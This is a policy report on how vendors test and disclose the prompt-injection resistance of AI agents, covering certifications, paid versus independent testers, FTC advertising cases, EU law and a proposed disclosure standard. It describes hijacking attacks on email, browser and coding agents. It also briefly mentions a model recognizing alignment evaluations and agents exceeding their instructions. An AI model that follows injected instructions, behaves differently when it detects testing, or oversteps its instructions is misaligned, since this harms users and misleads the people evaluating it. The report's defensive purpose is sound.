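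ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has to identify its risks, decide how to treat each one, assign responsibility and review the results. It chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It calls for policies on developing and using AI, assessments of AI's effects on people, and controls on data and on each stage of a system's life. The audit therefore comes closer to examining the agent itself, but the certificate still covers how the company manages AI, not how any product behaves.

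Suppose a company that sells an email assistant lists prompt injection among its risks. It names a responsible manager, adds an input filter, runs a static test every year, records the result and formally accepts the remaining risk. An auditor could find that the company had followed its process and renew all its certificates, even if a well-written email still hijacked the assistant half the time. This could happen without anyone lying, because none of the three standards sets a maximum attack success rate.

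The certificates are worth having for other reasons, since a company that removes old accounts and patches its servers is harder to break into by ordinary means, and those servers hold the agent's customer data. But Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between certificates and agent defenses, which is what one would expect from audits of this kind.

AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for AI agents, introduced in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. Unlike the older standards, it requires adversarial testing. A third party must test how the agent responds to hostile inputs, including prompt injections, and the certified company must repeat technical tests at least every quarter to keep the certificate. The quarterly schedule addresses a weakness of most outside tests, which describe a version of the product that customers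 may no longer have.

A requirement to test does not guarantee a good result. A buyer would need to know whether the testers adapted their attacks to the agent's defenses, what attack success rate they would accept, and which settings and connected tools they used. The insurance business gives the scheme's owner mixed incentives. An insurer has reason to be strict because it loses money when a certified agent fails, but it also needs enough companies to pass for the scheme to be worth selling.

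### The Illinois audits

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and is the first in any US state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois law resembles California's SB 53, which requires such developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. An audit based on similar requirements would check whether a developer manages severe risks as it has said it does. Auditors would have little reason to examine whether a browser agent leaks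 someone's email, so the Illinois audits will probably not cover ordinary product security.

The audits could cover agent hijacking indirectly. If a developer's published framework treats hijacked agents as a possible route to a large cyberattack, an auditor might ask to see the tests behind its safeguards. Those tests would cover only the developer's own systems. HubSpot trains no frontier models, so Breeze would fall outside the audits, as would most business agents on the market.

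### Payment, access and candor

A tester who depends on vendors for work has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own environmental auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took a random group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

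The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the funding source. But it supports Anthropic's stated preference for pooled funding, and it suggests that pooled funding should be combined with random assignment and rechecking.

Red teams have less need to lie than the Gujarat auditors did. A smoke reading is either accurate or not, but a red team can soften its result without writing anything false, by working fewer hours, accepting a narrow definition of success, or stopping once it has found a respectable number of problems. Rechecking the result would mean giving the same product to a second team, which few vendors do.

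There is less evidence from AI testing. Packetlabs warmly praises the security of HubSpot, its client, in a case study. But Trail of Bits published five successful attacks on a paying client's product, and Apollo's work for Anthropic revealed a 12% miss rate in auto mode. These examples suggest that a vendor's control over publication is at least as serious a problem as payment. They can't show that paid testers are usually candid, because the public sees only the reports that vendors agreed to release.

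An evaluator that refuses payment can still have ties to the companies it tests. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. METR has also said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

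The point about authority is right, because Anthropic can dismiss its outside examiners and a bank can't. The point about social ties is harder to judge, because METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to its hosts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." But METR was criticizing an argument, which harmed Anthropic less than a bad result about a product just before launch would have.

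The case for accepting such ties is that outside testers can't see enough without the company's cooperation. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without the companies' involvement, but only because anyone can download them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and the models' private reasoning. In return, it had to let each company approve which non-public facts it disclosed, and the report probably wouldn't exist if it had refused.

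Outside testers need a vendor's invitation less for prompt injection than for risks inside a laboratory, because the attacker is an outsider too. Brave needed only a copy of Comet, and Rehberger only a copy of Claude Code. One working attack from an ordinary account is enough to refute a claim that a product can't be hijacked. But measuring how often attacks succeed takes thousands of attempts, which could get an ordinary account suspended, and showing what the safeguards add takes a version without them. Vendors rarely give testers they haven't chosen permission for that many attempts or access to such a version.

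Uninvited testers are also biased, because a security researcher gains attention by breaking a well-known product and almost none by trying for a week and failing. Brave and LayerX also had something to sell. Reports from uninvited testers are good evidence that an attack exists, but poor evidence of how common such attacks are. A vendor could get much of the benefit of both kinds of tester by inviting people who had already broken its product, giving them the access they lacked, and agreeing in advance that they could publish the number of attempts and successes whatever the result.

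## When the law requires evidence for a security claim

Outside testers can show that a security claim is wrong, but they can't make the vendor withdraw it. The US rule most relevant to untested claims comes from advertising law and is about 50 years old. It requires a company to have evidence before it makes a factual claim, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

### The substantiation rule

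The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, set out the rule in 1972 in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. It reasoned that a buyer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" to find out whether a product works (BBB National Programs, *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, 2021).

The FTC's (1984) policy statement on substantiation explains how it applies the rule. Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. If an ad mentions evidence, such as by saying "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that evidence. If the ad implies stronger evidence, the advertiser must have whatever buyers would understand the ad to imply. For other objective claims, the advertiser needs a "reasonable basis". The FTC judges this by the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim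 is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

Expert opinion could matter most for a claim that an email assistant resists prompt injection. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues dismissed non-adaptive tests as nearly useless, so a vendor might struggle to find an expert who would defend a broad claim based on one. The same test could support a narrower claim, for example that the assistant blocked every attack in a named collection on a certain date. But the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

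A vendor that advertises strong protection in March without a reasonable basis breaks the law then, even if its product passes a red-team test in June. The FTC may consider the June result when it decides whether to sue or how broad an order to seek, but that result can't replace the evidence the vendor lacked in March. If the FTC instead charges that the claim was false, evidence from any date can count, including an attack discovered later.

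### Puffery and factual claims

The substantiation rule covers only objective claims. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) generally does not bring cases over puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, such as "Security you'll love."

"Blocks 99% of attacks" is a factual claim, because someone can count the attacks. It also implies that the vendor tested the product against attacks like those a customer will face. If the 99% comes from a list of old attacks, the vendor's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one most buyers will infer.

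"Our most secure release yet" is harder to classify. On its own, the slogan is vague enough that a vendor could call it puffery, but it compares two versions, and a tester could check which is easier to hijack. If it appears above a chart of attack success rates, buyers will reasonably read it as a summary of the chart, and the vendor should have results that support it.

Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that the same standards apply to claims made to businesses, and that many of the FTC's recent cases about exaggerated AI claims involved such claims. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied misleading marketing materials for others to use. A model developer could therefore face liability if it gives resellers a misleading security figure to repeat to customers.

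### Evolv and the "fully independent" test

Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that check people for weapons as they enter schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. In October 2022, according to the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

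Evolv's scanners could be set to catch more weapons or to ignore more laptops, but the company had promised both at once. Prompt injection filters have a similar tradeoff, so a vendor that advertises both security and usefulness needs evidence of both at the same settings.

Evolv advertised an outside test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences, all without disclosing it. These details come from *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Ferguson supported the case and now chairs the FTC. The FTC can therefore challenge a vendor for calling a commissioned red team "independent", separately from the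 red team's results.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers claims about the scanners' performance and about "testing, or the results of any testing". Such claims must not be misleading, and Evolv must have "competent and reliable evidence" for them. That means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

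Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The order excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they'd had a chance to judge for themselves. Evolv paid no money, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the provision the FTC used allows injunctions but not payments for past violations.

### Workado and the borrowed result

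Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had never tested this claim on the kinds of text its customers usually submitted, such as marketing copy. It had used a free model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis, and relied on the students' results from testing it on academic writing.

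The students had also published results for other kinds of text. On a mix of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Anyone at Workado who had read the full results would have seen that they contradicted the ad.

A company that quotes a model developer's attack success rate for its own agent makes the same mistake.

Workado also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires evidence of sufficient "quality, quantity, and timeliness" each time Workado repeats a claim about how well its detectors work. The Evolv order doesn't mention timeliness. A timeliness requirement could matter a lot for AI agents because they change so often.

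Workado must also keep any tests that contradict its claims for five years after it last makes those claims. A vendor under a similar order couldn't legally publish one good result and destroy the bad ones, but it could still leave them unpublished.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined, saying that a company's evidence can include such testing but that the order was already adequate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although the FTC said it had made no changes, so the earlier description may have been a mistake.

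### No case on prompt injection yet

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case about resistance to prompt injection. The closest is probably its case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The order settled allegations that the company made false or unsupported claims that its software was free of gender and racial bias. In the complaint, the FTC also challenged IntelliVision's claim that nobody could trick the software with a photo or video, treating this claim about resisting attackers like any other factual claim.

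The FTC's AI cases in 2026 have mostly concerned invented features and promised earnings. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" service. The companies had said the service used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that it didn't listen to anyone and consisted of reselling email lists (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

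The FTC has also become more cautious about regulating AI products themselves. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the potential for customers to misuse the tool didn't show that Rytr had broken the law. DiResta concludes that the agency has reduced enforcement aimed at AI's capabilities but still pursues false claims about them. A case about an unsupported security claim would fit that policy.

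The FTC also confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating possible dangers to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest agent developers, legal demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to a person familiar with them cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Investigators could use all three to compare what each company told customers with what it knew. But the demands are not accusations, and the incidents behind the investigation mainly involved agents exceeding their instructions, not strangers hijacking them.

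### The state suits against OpenAI

A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on October 14, 2026. They allege that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to Curi. Such an allegation depends on whether what OpenAI told people about the product was misleading.

In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. In principle, a company could be liable for inadequate safeguards even if it had never advertised its product as safe.

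The allegations in both suits are unproven, and neither suit is mainly about prompt injection. But if courts hold a developer liable for inadequate safeguards, customers whose AI agent is hijacked might argue that the vendor should have foreseen the attack and tested for it.

### European duties

European Union law regulates the security of some products regardless of what their makers advertise. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network, along with any cloud processing the product depends on. It would normally cover a browser or coding agent that people download, but not a service they use only through a website.

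Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and test it regularly. They must keep test reports in a technical file, which authorities can demand but buyers have no right to see. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but browsers are on a list of "important" products that need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer follows recognized standards, so the makers of AI browsers may need one. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and the main requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

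It isn't clear how the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will apply to prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a working injection seems to qualify. A strict reading of the ban could keep almost every agent off the market, because manufacturers know that some attacks on their agents succeed. But the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment, so regulators may accept an agent if its manufacturer has limited the damage an attack can do.

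Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in credit scoring or hiring, including an agent that ranks job applicants. A general email assistant would not usually count. The article requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life, including, where appropriate, protection against inputs designed to make the model fail, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, so business customers should learn at least something about the result.

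These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Do vendors test more or say less?

A vendor can comply with American advertising law by getting evidence for a claim or by dropping the claim, which is cheaper. The email that Workado had to send its customers includes the sentence "We've stopped making those claims," with no mention of a better test. An agent vendor could likewise avoid the cost of a test by replacing "blocks 99% of attacks" with "built with security in mind."

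Requiring evidence for security claims helps buyers somewhat, because they are better off with no figure than with an unfounded one. But the law can also discourage honest vendors from publishing figures, because a published attack success rate gives regulators, competitors and shareholders' lawyers a precise claim to check.

The law also limits what vendors can leave unsaid, because omitting an important fact can deceive buyers. According to DiResta, the FTC warned in a July 2026 proposal about AI accuracy that companies can't correct a misleading impression with a disclosure buried in the terms of service. If the FTC took the same view of security, a vendor that advertised a perfect test result couldn't rely on a disclaimer deep in its documentation that the feature is no guarantee.

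Fear of lawsuits may either discourage or encourage testing. A bad result in a vendor's files could help prove that it knew its product was weak, which is a reason not to test. But in a case about inadequate safeguards, a failure to test could be part of the accusation.

The financial risk from the FTC has been small so far. The $930,000 from the "Active Listening" cases would be trivial for a large AI developer. Without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then sue in federal court to get any money (DLA Piper, 2026). An order can be a heavier burden than the payment, since Workado's order lasts 20 years.

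Nobody seems to have measured how these rules affect security testing of agents. Judging by the incentives, American advertising law probably does more to make vendors careful about their wording than to make them test. The European rules are more likely to increase testing, because a vendor can't avoid them by saying less.

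## What an honest security disclosure would contain

A vendor can stay out of legal trouble by saying nothing specific about security, but then its customers learn nothing. A disclosure standard would specify what a vendor must publish alongside any claim that its agent resists attack. Most of its requirements already appear in proposals for other kinds of AI testing. A good standard for agents would have nine items, each of which would keep readers from making a particular mistake.

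### What the testers attacked

The vendor should start with the threat model. Without it, a buyer of an email assistant may assume that a test of attacks in strangers' emails also covers attacks through shared calendars, and the vendor can later dismiss an embarrassing attack as out of scope.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state what result would have disproved their conclusion, and whether they decided this before the test. The same rule would work well for security. If a vendor announces before testing that it will delay a launch if testers break more than one scenario in 50, it will find it hard to go ahead when they break five in 50.

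The disclosure should then give the exact version and configuration tested: the model and its reasoning setting, the harness, the connected tools, the permissions and the safeguards. It should also say whether new customers get these settings by default, so that they don't rely on a test of a product they don't have. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives much the same list, because OpenAI has found that changing only the harness can determine whether a model shows an ability at all.

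A disclosure should report results separately for each surface, with safeguards on and off. An average can hide the result for the one surface a customer depends on. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) points out that readers who see only the result with safeguards may credit the model with security that comes from the system around it. The result without safeguards can also mislead, because it overstates the risk to people who use the finished product.

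### How hard the attackers tried

The vendor should say whether the attackers revised their attacks to beat this product, what they knew about its defenses, and how much time, money and computing power they had. Otherwise a reader may assume that a product that resisted a list of old attacks would also resist a determined attacker. OpenAI's principle is that a test should match the adversary, so a claim about resisting experts needs a test using "the strongest credible end-to-end attack strategy under a defined budget".

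In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, which OpenAI cites, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget. An automated attacker could easily show the same pattern. If the attack success rate was still rising when the testers stopped, the vendor should say so, because attackers with larger budgets would probably do better.

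For tests of what models can do, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. The same figure would be useful in reports on attacks. If an attempt costs the attacker 50 cents and 2% of attempts succeed, each success costs $25 on average. That is a small amount for someone after a company's bank details but too much for someone sending junk mail to millions of people.

The vendor should give the counts behind every percentage: the number of scenarios, attempts per scenario, successful attempts, and scenarios with at least one successful attempt. It should also give a confidence interval that accounts for repeated attempts at the same scenario. These figures help keep readers from treating a small or lucky test as precise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions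 correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. Likewise, an agent that blocks 87 of 100 attacks may be no better than one that blocks 83.

### Who ran the test, and what has happened since

A buyer should be able to see who chose the test, who ran it, who paid for it, and who could edit the report. Otherwise a test that the vendor shaped can pass for an independent one. Evaluation reports rarely include this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems. Only three had anything on how the company selected people, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described people hired to provide a human comparison, not the evaluators.

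The vendor should also say how many tests it commissioned, so that it can't run five and publish only the best one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes standard terms of engagement for auditors, to stop companies shopping for a lenient one. It also proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. A vendor that doesn't use this scheme could still tell readers which facts the testers checked and which they took on trust.

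An honest disclosure should list the kinds of attack that still work, confirmed break-ins, and any surface where the new version does worse than the old one. Without this list, buyers could mistake a vendor's silence for a clean record. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a September 2026 paper that draws on the views of 23 experts, reports that no security reporting standard exists for agents. Until one does, a vendor could give the date, surface, consequences and state of the fix for each break-in, as HubSpot did for its Jinjava flaw.

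The disclosure also needs a dated list of changes to the product since the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with conditions under which it automatically lapses. For an agent, those might be a new model, a new tool that can send data out, or a safeguard that is no longer on by default. None of the 20 reports in the audit card study included such conditions.

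Finally, the vendor should list which protections it treats as security boundaries, meaning it promises to fix any bypass, and which it considers best-effort features. Customers would then know which protections they can rely on without first hijacking the product to see how the vendor responds. The Frontier Model Forum draws a related distinction between deterministic controls, such as a block on network access, and probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags attacks. Deterministic controls are the natural candidates for security boundaries, but a vendor might enforce a limit in software and still decline to promise a fix if someone gets around it.

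### The "not adversarially tested" label

Most products will have gaps in their results. The vendor should label a surface "not adversarially tested" if nobody has attacked it with methods adapted to the product. If the vendor has run only a static test on that surface, it can publish the result but should keep the label.

This label is much more informative than a blank. When Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for an agent, readers couldn't tell whether the company had never commissioned a test or, like Perplexity, had kept one private. The label would settle the question because it is a statement of fact by the vendor.

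It would also give vendors a respectable way to admit a gap. The audit card study scored reports on openness, not on the quality of the work. A report could get full marks for the review process item by stating that there was no review process and explaining why. A security disclosure should likewise count as complete when the vendor labels an untested surface as untested.

A disclosure should label each untested surface rather than put one warning on the whole product. A general warning that "some features may not have been tested" would soon appear on every product, and buyers would stop reading it. But if a disclosure gives a test result for email and labels shared documents as untested, a buyer knows to leave shared documents disconnected.

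### What existing proposals already ask for

System cards come closest to an honest security disclosure, since some already give results by surface and by safeguard setting. But most describe a model rather than an agent, and few of the agents in the Index had their own system card.

Several proposals for evaluation reports cover other items. For example, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety research, includes a template for agents with fields for the threat model, the agent's tools and guardrails, and red-team success rates.

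| Item | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | McCaslin and colleagues, *Audit Cards*, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* |
| Version and configuration | McCaslin and colleagues, *Audit Cards*, OpenAI, ISED |
| Results by surface, with and without safeguards | In part: McCaslin and colleagues (active safeguards, alternative conditions), *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (breakdowns by tool) |
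| Attackers' methods, knowledge and budget | OpenAI; in part, *Audit Cards* (access and resources) |
| Counts and uncertainty | McCaslin and colleagues; in part, ISED and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (confidence intervals) |
| Who chose, ran and paid for the test | *Audit Cards*; in part, Brundage and colleagues and ISED (financial ties, conflicts of interest) |
| Known failures and regressions | In part: *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (examples of failures) |
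| Changes since the test | *Audit Cards* and Brundage and colleagues (conditions for expiry) |
| Security boundaries | None of these |

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard for benchmarks in chemistry and biology, not for red teaming, but they think it would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Samadi describes a similar idea in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, under which the company's risk reports should cover the threats, how well the mitigations work, and the remaining risk. A safety case would suit an agent whose security comes from limits that someone can check in the software.

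The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief on agent security recommends controls for developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users, but it doesn't recommend that vendors publish test results. It lists the lack of standard benchmarks and adversarial testing methods as an open problem, which may explain the omission.

Government guidance has a similar gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, excludes red-team testing and evaluations of agents from its *Best Practice* (2026). The document therefore doesn't cover prompt injection tests of agents, which fall into both categories. The draft guidelines announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* cover agents and have a section on reporting results, but they are limited to automated benchmarks.

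More work on standards is under way, but none of it appears to have produced a public disclosure standard for agent security so far. NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and asked for comments on threat models and red teaming, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST is also planning sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In August it published a draft method for organizations to design their own AI evaluations, including those of agents, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards institute. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped start to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors.

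### One claim rewritten for three states of evidence

Suppose a vendor wants to launch an email assistant with the claim "Our agent is protected against prompt injection." What the vendor can honestly say depends on its evidence.

If nobody has tested the product, the vendor could write:

> Our assistant can read and send your email. It can't delete messages or change your account settings, and we will treat any way around those limits as a flaw to fix. A filter looks for hidden instructions in incoming messages. We have not adversarially tested the assistant, so we don't know how often an attacker could trick it into sending private messages to a stranger.

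This version is still useful without the word "protected", because a customer can check the limits and the last sentence describes the harm those limits don't prevent.

After a static test, the vendor could replace the last sentence:

> In September we tested version 2.3, on its default settings, against 600 published attacks hidden in emails. The assistant resisted 588. We have not adversarially tested it, which means nobody has tried attacks designed to beat our filter.

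The vendor should not shorten this to "98% effective". It could add a confidence interval, but the interval would apply only to attacks like these.

Now suppose that an outside firm has run an adaptive test:

> In October a security firm that we chose and paid spent three weeks attacking version 2.3 with its default settings. Its testers knew how our filter works and revised attacks that failed. They made up to 100 attempts at each of 60 scenarios and got the assistant to send out a private message in 4 of them (7%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 16%). With the filter off, they succeeded in 31. This was our only outside test, and we have not changed the product since. We don't treat the filter as a security boundary. We have not adversarially tested attacks through shared calendars.

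The full disclosure is too long for an advertisement. The company could write "Outside experts who knew our defenses got through in 4 of 60 scenarios" on the launch page and link to the rest, including the number of attempts that succeeded.

The third version of the disclosure has the best evidence but probably sounds the most alarming. In the static test, 2% of attacks worked, while in the adaptive test, attackers succeeded in 7% of scenarios. A hurried reader might conclude that the product had become less secure, although both tests used the same product and the second had better attackers.

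### What a vendor can disclose without a new test

Six of the nine items need no new testing. Any vendor can write down its threat model, its configuration, who ran and paid for past tests, the failures it knows about, what it has changed, and which protections it will vouch for. It can also apply the label to everything else. If it has already run a test, it also has the counts.

Writing such a disclosure still takes some staff time and probably a lawyer's. The audit card study acknowledges that fuller reporting is a burden, especially for smaller organizations. But McCaslin and colleagues fit their template into three pages, and an agent vendor with no test results would need less space.

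The other items require attacking the product. The cheapest addition is usually to repeat an existing test with the safeguards off, since the vendor already has the attacks and scenarios. A new adaptive test costs much more because skilled people or a strong automated attacker must work on each surface. A vendor that can afford only one adaptive test should choose the surface that strangers can reach most easily and where a hijacked agent could do the most harm.

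### Objections

None of the nine items requires the wording of attacks, so disclosing them need not help attackers in the way vendors often warn that details do. ISED suggests giving the public a general description, possibly giving more detail to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and giving the developer everything it needs to fix the problem. When a developer has to leave out something important, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement.

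Some of the public items could help an attacker a little, since a table of results by surface shows the weakest surface and a list of known failures provides ideas for attacks. But attackers can learn much of this by experimenting on their own accounts, while most buyers can't, so publishing usually helps buyers more. A short delay makes sense, though, for a serious flaw that the vendor is about to fix.

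Small firms can fairly object to the cost, since a few weeks of expert attacks could use up a start-up's security budget. The label partly addresses this objection, because a firm that can't pay for a test can still complete the disclosure. Automated benchmarks are also affordable, and NIST considers them particularly useful for organizations short of time, expertise or money. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, but it concerns general-purpose models and might never help a small company that builds agents on them.

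Large vendors would still have an advantage, because they could replace the label with results. Small firms may do better to restrict what their agents can do, since those limits are easier to check than a filter.

The strongest objection to candid disclosure is that it brings vendors bad headlines. Samadi's study of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o shows how a qualification can get lost. The card gave the model a "Medium" risk score for persuasion, although its voice mode rated low and its text mode only marginally crossed the threshold. Readers are more likely to remember "Medium" than "marginally". Similarly, the headline "experts hijack email assistant" would spread much faster than the fact that the experts had 100 attempts at each scenario and knew how the filter worked.

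Vendors can reduce this risk by putting the number and its conditions in the same sentence, so that a reporter who quotes one is likely to quote both. A common format would help more, because a competitor with no results would have to show "not adversarially tested" in the same place. Large customers could establish such a format by requiring it from every bidder. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI systems. Until buyers require disclosure, the first vendor to publish will probably be at a disadvantage.

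The last objection is that vendors will learn to game any standard metric. They certainly will if the standard prescribes a fixed set of attacks, so it should specify what vendors report and let testers choose the attacks. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has picked.

When a shared test is useful for comparing products, its operator can keep the attacks secret. NIST started a program in July 2026 that tests AI models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the data stops developers from training on the answers, but a hidden set of attacks is still a static test.

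A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. OpenAI cites an evaluation in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. The model answered correctly anyway, but 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that it recognized an alignment evaluation. If an agent resists an injection only because the scenario looks artificial, the result will overstate its resistance to real injections. Testers should read a sample of the agent's reasoning for signs that it recognized the test and report what they find.

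Vendors could also game the disclosure by choosing a very narrow threat model. The standard can't prevent that, but it would make the choice visible. A buyer who reads that the attacker "cannot send the user email" will know the result doesn't apply to an email assistant.

### What to ask when there is no disclosure

Most buyers will have to ask for this information themselves. A few questions cover the most important points:

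1. Who last tried to hijack this product, and did they change their attacks when the first ones failed?
2. How many scenarios did they try, how many attempts did they make at each, and how many scenarios did they break?
3. Did they test the version, settings and connected tools that we would use?
4. If a stranger's message takes over the agent, what is the worst it can do, and what in the software would stop it?
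5. If we find a way past one of your protections, will you treat it as a flaw and fix it?

"We haven't tested that" is a useful answer to the first question, and better than a list of certificates. A vendor that says testers broke nothing should be able to answer the second question.

Buyers can partly check the answer to the fifth question. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents in the Index had a bug bounty or another program for reporting flaws. Their rules often specify whether prompt injection counts.

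The fourth question matters most if the vendor can't answer the others. A buyer can often work out the answer from the agent's permissions, and can change it by disconnecting an account, removing the ability to send messages, or requiring approval for payments. If the worst outcome is still unacceptable after these changes, the buyer should wait for adversarial testing.
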